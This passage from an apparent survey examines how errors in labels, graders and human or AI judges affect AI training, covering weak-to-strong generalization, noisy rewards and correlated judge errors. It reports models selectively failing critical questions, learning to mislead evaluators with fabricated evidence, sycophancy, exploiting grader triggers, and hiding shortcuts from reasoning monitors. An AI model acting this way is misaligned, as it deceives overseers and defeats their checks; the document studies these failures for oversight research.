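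UK AISI pursues similar guarantees but points out a weakness in them. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is now the trained system's error rate, not the judge's. This guarantee treats the failures as randomly spread across the questions. UK AISI warns that, in the worst case, a sufficiently advanced model could control which questions it fails on.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 0.1% are wrong, and ten of the answers are used to decide whether critical software is safe to release. If the errors fall at random, one affects a critical decision about once every hundred days. A model that chose its errors could get all ten critical decisions wrong every day with the same error rate. A random check of 1,000 answers would find about one error in either case.

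The theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers to most questions from a distribution, but the wrong answers could still fall on the critical questions. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers each question separately, so a lie about a critical release is no harder to catch than one about a trivial matter. This solves the problem only if the judge is right about the endpoints and someone runs the repeated debates on the critical questions.

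UK AISI mentions averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything, but says high-stakes uses need something more robust. Averaging would not remove a persistent error about the critical release.

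## Experiments that put errors into training labels

The theorems on debate, like most of the earlier ones, allow for the worst pattern of errors that fits their assumptions. Experiments can show how ordinary training responds to a particular pattern. Researchers usually start with labels they trust, replace some with wrong ones, train a model on the result, and test it against the correct labels.

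### Image classifiers with mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

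A random label is right one time in ten. With 100 random labels for every label known to be correct, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit are correct, and each wrong digit appears about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, and a network can detect that small lead with enough data. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows, if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes. For ten digits that limit is 90%, and 89% of the labels were wrong in the most extreme MNIST run.

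The noise does increase the amount of data needed. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled images when randomly labeled ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and 10,000 at 50 to 1. Including the randomly labeled images, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favored one particular wrong digit, making that digit increasingly common. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to around 50%. They did not test cases where the wrong digit was more common than the right one, and their errors never depended on anything about an image except its class.

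Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* discusses what this means for alignment. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that people who rate an AI system's actions will make mistakes, so training favours a system that models the rating process. The optimist, Simplicia, cites the MNIST results and asks why biased ratings would cause human extinction rather than just "a small performance reduction". The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers.

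In the comments, one reader pointed out that the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one in these experiments. If raters are wrong more often than right about some kind of answer, the same results suggest that the network will learn the wrong label. Another reader replied that calling a "1" a "7" in a large minority of cases is also a simple, predictable error, and it did little harm. But a classifier outputs only its most probable label, so it can learn that people call a "1" a "7" 30% of the time and still output "1". A language model that samples its answers from what it has learned would give the wrong one about 30% of the time.

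The critics' interpretation is better because it explains why accuracy drops suddenly when a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one. It also fits the earlier example of the overseer who approves false citations, where the learner adopted the wrong rule once the overseer missed more than half of them. But it doesn't explain why accuracy on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, fell well before any wrong label was as common as the correct one. A shortage of data may be part of the reason.

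### Strong models trained by weaker ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used label errors that a model actually makes. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a human overseer and the large one for an AI system more capable than its overseer.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trains a strong model on labels from a weak model, which contain errors. It measures how much the strong model recovers of the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. With image classifiers, the weak model was right 56.6% of the time. The strong model was right 74.9% of the time when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the weak model's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42%.

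With models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks. They recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and about 10% on predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to current alignment practice. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that favours the strong model's confident predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. This raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student.

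It is hard to tell how much of the remaining error the strong model copied from the weak one. One reader of Davis's dialogue estimated from the published graphs that, out of every 100 questions on a typical language task, the strong model got 34 wrong and shared the weak model's mistake on 28 of them. But another reader pointed out that two models trained on correct labels would also fail on some of the same hard questions.

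Burns and colleagues ran controlled comparisons that avoid this ambiguity. In one of them, the models were simple linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions using features taken from a language model. The weak supervisor used only some of the features, so the student, which had all of them, could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. They compared three sets of labels:

| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
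|---|---|
| The weak classifier's own mistakes | little better than the weak classifier |
| Random flips, at the same error rate | much more accurate than its labels |
| The weak classifier's mistakes plus random flips | about as accurate as the weak classifier |

In the third case, training averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, although the student had no information about which were which.

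Burns and colleagues also flipped the same number of correct labels in several patterns on the language tasks. Recovery varied greatly between patterns. When the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, the student soon learned to copy them, but with random flips it often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme case, they added a sentence to every question stating the weak model's answer, which the student could simply copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the extra loss term it fell from about 80% to 5%.

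Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes in the ordinary experiments, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that very capable models may be much better at imitating people than the large models they tested were at imitating small ones.

Later work studied how long to train. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed simplified networks with plentiful data and found that the student corrects its teacher's mistakes early in training but may get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training too long on weak labels. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

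*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers biased by misleading patterns in their training data. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge by the background. In the paper's theoretical model, a student with enough labels always improves on such a teacher if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped across several image benchmarks and ten teacher–student pairs. *Trust Functions* (2026) also tries to select the labels worth learning from, and notes that students of weak teachers still trail models trained on correct labels.

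Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why a supervisor's accuracy is such a poor guide to its usefulness. A student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels filters out the errors it can't represent and inherits the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the resulting student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Unlabelled data may not reveal whether a student will be better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but a student trained on the same supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor in one and does worse in the other.

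### Preference labels

Developers often ask human raters which of two responses is better. *Preference optimization* trains a language model directly on these choices, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse two kinds of rater error: errors that are equally likely for every pair, and errors that are more likely when the two responses are close in quality.

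Under their assumptions about the data, and for a limited number of training steps, the model's error rate stays below a fixed bound for any flip rate up to

1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln *N* / *N*) ).

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and γ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster in the model's internal representation. The square root is about 0.08 for 1,000 pairs and 0.01 for 100,000, so a large data set can tolerate flip rates close to one half. Looser clusters lower the tolerable flip rate. Lowering γ from 2 to 0.2 raises the factor in front from 2 to 11, and offsetting that increase takes about 47 times as many pairs starting from 1,000, or about 40 times as many starting from 100,000. Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on preferences with flipped labels, and found that accuracy fell at different rates depending on properties of the data such as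 clustering.

Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in a popular set of human preferences are noise. If those errors were random, the theorem suggests that a large enough data set could make up for them. But in both of their models, the rater picks the better response more often than not on *every* pair. Neither model covers a rater who reliably prefers the response with impressive false references. The estimates of total noise don't show how much of it comes from consistent errors like this.

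### Automatic graders with known flaws

Developers train many reasoning models with automatic graders, which compare a model's final answer with an answer key or run its program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such graders.

Suppose a grader accepts wrong responses with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, and nothing else affects its errors. A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference is

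*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A common training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This method uses only differences in reward, so grading errors multiply the training signal by *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the grader's two error rates. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.7, which should mostly slow learning down. At *J* = 0 the rewards contain no information about which responses are correct, and below zero they favour wrong responses.

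| Grader's error | Model or task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random: reversed verdicts on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.0% correct, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Random: reversed verdicts on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | training collapsed |
| Random: *J* = 0.3 | writing code | score of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors |
| Systematic: tests accept some wrong programs | writing code | rewards rose by 8.4 points, accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
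| Systematic: answer key contains the model's own wrong answers | mathematics | accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 with 100% |
| Systematic: accepts anything containing "python" | arithmetic | 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% without errors |
| Systematic: a language-model judge accepts typical opening phrases | answering questions | 94% of responses became "Thought Process:" |

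Llama collapsed at 30% random errors although *J* was still 0.4, so *J* does not fully explain the effects of even random errors. Random errors also lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in some studies with limited training and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The damage from systematic errors depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. The faulty programming tests did little harm because the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs they accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares graders that consistently misjudge responses with a certain property, or trigger. One trigger, the word "python", is easier to learn because a model can add it to any response. The loss in accuracy depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much more reward it earned with the trigger than without. When the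 trigger worked only half the time, the extra reward was too small and the model did not exploit it. Models also learned to avoid false rejections, and one switched to Chinese when the grader rejected answers in English.

In runs that would otherwise have stalled, using a correct grader every ten steps only delayed the stall. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

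Developers can also correct the rewards mathematically if they know the grader's error rates, much as a learner in the statistical query model can correct averages for random noise. Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections help when the grader has one fixed error rate for correct responses and another for wrong ones. One of these corrections failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. No one had tested the corrections on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

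### Improvement without information

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which *J* = 0 and training should teach the model nothing. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on a newer set of problems.

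Shao and colleagues attribute the result to *clipping*, a limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. Under random rewards, clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing code, which works well on such problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

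Memorization may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in other model families, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a training signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. An early version of an OLMo model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real math problems, as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained anything to learn from, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

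A model's improvement after training on flawed labels is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report results with random rewards, use more than one model family, and test on problems newer than the models' training data.

### Correct examples that strengthen the wrong ones

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding correct examples, which lowers the share of bad ones, makes the misalignment worse.

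Their simplest case uses MNIST again. They started with a classifier trained on correct labels and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the fine-tuning data, the share rose to 60.5%.

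Before the correct examples were added, the classifier could use either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 to predict the label "7". The correct examples ruled out the shapes, so the classifier learned to predict "7" from the patch, and did so on other digits too. Adding 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not have this effect.

The same thing happened with misalignment in a language model, Qwen3-8B. The bad examples were answers that met a task's stated scoring criterion without doing what the task was for, and they all came with a prompt saying that only passing the grading script mattered. Clarke and colleagues kept the size of the training set at 970 and varied the share of bad examples:

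| Training data | Misaligned answers under that prompt |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.3% |
| All examples bad | 6.7% |
| 20% bad, the rest the model's own ordinary answers | 15.7% |

With a normal prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Someone who tested the bad examples on their own, or tested the final model only with normal prompts, would have found almost nothing wrong.

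To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model. If *n*ₚ is the number of bad examples and *n*꜀ the number of correct ones, the share of the bad behaviour that the model shows when the distinguishing feature is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀)).

*q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the correct examples resemble the bad ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the distinguishing feature. If we set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500 for illustration, *L* is 3% with 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching correct examples raises *L* to 76%.

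This roughly matches another experiment, in which the bad examples were 5,000 lists of numbers. A model wrote them under instructions to answer in German, in response to requests that all included the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists from ordinary requests with other names or no name, it answered in German on 72% of questions that mentioned Michael. In several versions of this experiment, they removed the names from all the examples, and the effect disappeared.

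Correct data doesn't always strengthen the misalignment. Math word problems didn't, because they were too different from the bad examples. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which correct data weakened an attack or made no difference. In their own tests, fine-tuning on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt. The result matters for overseers whose errors have something in common. If one rater handles all the medical questions and approves false citations, correct labels for similar questions on other topics could teach the model that false citations are acceptable in medicine.

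### Known truth and chosen errors

In all of these experiments, the researchers could tell when a student had started copying its teacher or when a model's rewards had stopped reflecting its accuracy, because they had correct labels to compare the trained model with. A developer whose only labels come from a fallible overseer would see high agreement with the overseer whether or not training had gone wrong.

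The researchers also chose which errors to study. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to pick errors that do little harm, such as randomly flipped labels, but that these are very unlike the human errors that matter for overseeing more capable systems. Their small models may also be poor stand-ins for people, because the two can get different questions wrong. An experiment with the trigger "python" can show how much damage a model does by exploiting a flaw, but not whether a real grader has such a flaw.

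Injected errors usually stay at the rate the experimenter sets, while a real overseer's error rate can depend on the system being judged. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automatic grader without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A test that used the weak model's error rate for both would have assumed that the grader accepts 32% of the strong model's wrong answers, when it actually accepted 83%.

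## How real overseers err

Researchers usually study how real overseers err by giving people or models questions with known answers. They can then check whether the errors follow a pattern, whether several overseers make the same ones, and whether errors become more common as the system learns.

### People who cannot check the answer

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people can spot a model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that people simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best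 when they sent none. People may also send more messages about harder questions, though, so this isn't proof. On a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages made no difference.

The suggested strategy can give high accuracy without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so they are right 70% of the time. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, they get 85% right. But they then approve every mistake the model makes on the questions they can't answer, so their approval would provide no information there as a training signal (*J* = 0 in the earlier formula for graders). Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person no longer improves accuracy.

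Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

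The main experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, an insignificant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have done about as well without any research.

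Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, although over the whole task their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one wrote about a legal question. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

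These errors are systematic because they depend on the model's output. A majority vote would not remove them if most voters lean toward the same wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as multi-turn debates.

### Training on approval

GPT-4's answers in that experiment were fixed in advance, but a model in training can learn which wrong answers people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after training that rewarded approval.

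In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For the passages, they trained one reward model on the verdicts of evaluators who had no time limit and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

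| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluators without a time limit | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators were also no less careful the second time. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

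Before training, the evaluators were poor judges but still rejected more than half of the wrong answers about passages. After training, they approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. They must therefore have been wrong more often than right about some kinds of answer, which bounded noise rules out. In the earlier example of the false citations, a learner adopted the wrong rule under the same condition. A developer who measured the evaluators' error rate before training and relied on a theorem for bounded noise would have made an assumption that training would break.

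The trained models had become better at producing errors that these evaluators miss. When answering questions about passages, they made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted flaw, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

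The researchers repeated the training with correct labels, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. The outputs became more correct. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than before. The training method that worked with perfect labels had mostly made wrong answers more convincing when the labels were flawed. This is unusually direct evidence that a noise-free result can fail to transfer, although it comes from fairly small models on two tasks.

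The study also gives rough evidence that evaluators share errors. Two students' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63, while a student's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. If students erred independently, given whether a program is correct, the correlation between two students' verdicts would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The much higher figure suggests that they tend to miss the same faults, as they would if they all tried a few simple inputs and the program failed only on large ones. A second student would then remove less error than the theorems for independent noise imply, and high agreement between raters would be weak evidence that they are right.

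### Judges that are also language models

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and may have more knowledge. A model acting as judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company or family as the judge.

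Using a judge from a different family doesn't solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to about 8,700 difficult questions. They measured similarity by how often two models agree beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracies. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

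Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, judges will share more of a system's errors just as people become less able to find them on their own. In the weak-to-strong setup described earlier, students improved more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. These findings are correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do.

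A panel of judges can help only if its members err differently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth when the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompts. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. These figures describe how precisely the panel's average can be known and don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of responses, a test that treated all votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

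Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on almost 5%, so when one errs, the other does too about 60% of the time. On a safety data set, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

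Other studies find the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items were reports of a contradiction where the reference label gave a different answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automatic judge.

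However, some of these shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the questions. Each judge then appears to be wrong about 8% of the time. Nearly all the judges disagree with each wrong label, so their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46 even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report that check for the panel of ten small models, which were wrong 37% of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. For judges with over 90% accuracy, a few bad labels could account for much of the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges a similar problem, that its data cannot separate shared flaws in the judges from unstated conventions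 and disagreements among the human raters.

### Two training signals that went wrong

Developers rarely publish details of flawed training signals, but two companies have described their own. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

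According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off.

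The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that the update had added to training. If users approve of flattery, their ratings will reinforce it in training and make it look like an improvement in testing. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

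It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and thought the changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Its account doesn't describe a version of the model with the other changes but without the ratings, or one trained on better judgments of the same conversations.

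*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

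An overseer who relied on the written reasoning could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. Training raised the overseer's error rate, as it did for Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. It doesn't show what would have happened with a penalty that correctly identified every shortcut. The run was also small and not part of any model Google released.

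### When the answer key is wrong

Measuring any of these error rates requires a reference more reliable than the overseer. Wen and colleagues checked judgments of the passages against the answers of three to five readers who had no time limit, and judgments of the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem. Such references also contain errors, and checking them takes experts.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, had experts check material for a collection of data sets on finding mistakes. In some sets, nearly every item was clear enough to use, such as one based on difficult science questions, where 382 of 396 passed. Only 222 of 319 passed in a set of medical questions selected to be hard for models, and 120 of 192 passed in a set on Lojban. An item that failed may have a wrong answer or just an ambiguous question, and a model's score on it means little in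 either case.

Selecting hard questions can raise the share of wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of 10,000 questions, and a model knows the correct answer to 95% of them. The model's answers will differ from the key on about 490 questions where the key is right and on nearly all of the 200 where it is wrong, so almost 30% of the model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key. For a model that knows 99% of the answers, the share is about two thirds. Training that model further on the questions it seemed to get wrong would mostly teach it errors, even though 98% of the original key was correct.

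Audits find only the errors that auditors can recognise. If two auditors work separately, a method from wildlife surveys can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all errors. Her 30 errors therefore suggest a total of about 60. Together the auditors have found 50, which leaves about 10 that both missed. But the calculation assumes that the auditors miss errors independently. If the data contain another 60 errors that look correct to both of them, the estimate is still 60.

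## The case for and against assuming perfect labels first

If auditors can share an overseer's blind spots, nobody can be sure how often that overseer is wrong. Researchers can build this uncertainty into their theories from the start or first study an overseer who never errs. Both approaches have defenders, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has given arguments for each.

### Cheap refutations

Christiano describes his theoretical research as alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI system and looking for a plausible story in which it fails badly. He returns to looking for algorithms after finding one such story, so he can reject an idea without training a model. He can also use extreme toy cases, because he wants an algorithm that works even in those cases. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

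Perfect labels suit this approach because failures usually carry over to the noisy setting. A method guaranteed to work for any overseer who gets up to 10% of labels wrong must also work for one who gets none wrong, so a method that fails with perfect labels cannot have that guarantee. Similarly, if no method can solve a problem with perfect labels, none can solve it with 10% random noise, because a developer with perfect labels could flip 10% of them at random and run any method that worked on noisy ones.

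A method that fails with perfect labels could still work with noisy ones, because mistakes can carry information. Suppose an evaluator approves a plan for guarding the diamond, and an investigation later finds that a thief swapped it. Training on the corrected label penalises a reporter that repeats what the evaluator believed, but not one that simulates the investigators. Researchers who assume that evaluators are never fooled have no such cases, and might reject a method that needs them.

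Christiano doesn't always start from perfect labels. In his failure story for ordinary human feedback, hacked cameras fool people into approving a bad plan, so the proposal fails because of human error. He favours testing each proposal on the simple case most likely to break it, which for some proposals is one where a human makes a mistake.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI system hard on an exact measure of what we want would not make it pursue that measure in new environments. His example is natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. If he is right, a potentially fatal problem remains even with perfect labels, and researchers can study it without modelling the overseer.

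### Problems that stay hard under ideal conditions

Yudkowsky's article *unbounded analysis* defends a related simplification, assuming unlimited computing power. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow necessarily from its starting point and an opponent's moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Even with unlimited computing power, Poe would not have known what the machine should compute. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what solving it involves.

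By the same reasoning, researchers who can't say how to train an honest system with perfect labels don't yet understand the task. But the article also warns against simplifying away the confusing part. Its example is an AI system that has to design a successor with the same goals. The problem becomes easy if the system can simulate its successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the original, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable. Yudkowsky advises stating exactly what the simplification removed and requiring the next solution to handle it.

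He describes a second trap, in which a researcher puts the confusing part into a term nobody knows how to calculate. The earlier bound on true error, 2η + ε, can have this problem. The theorem is correct, but it is little help in judging whether a system is safe if nobody can estimate η, the share of wrong labels.

A rough test of whether assuming perfect labels is useful is whether the problem stays hard under that assumption. Eliciting latent knowledge is still hard with perfect labels, so there is something left to study. Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour becomes mostly easy if the person never makes mistakes, so the assumption removes most of the difficulty.

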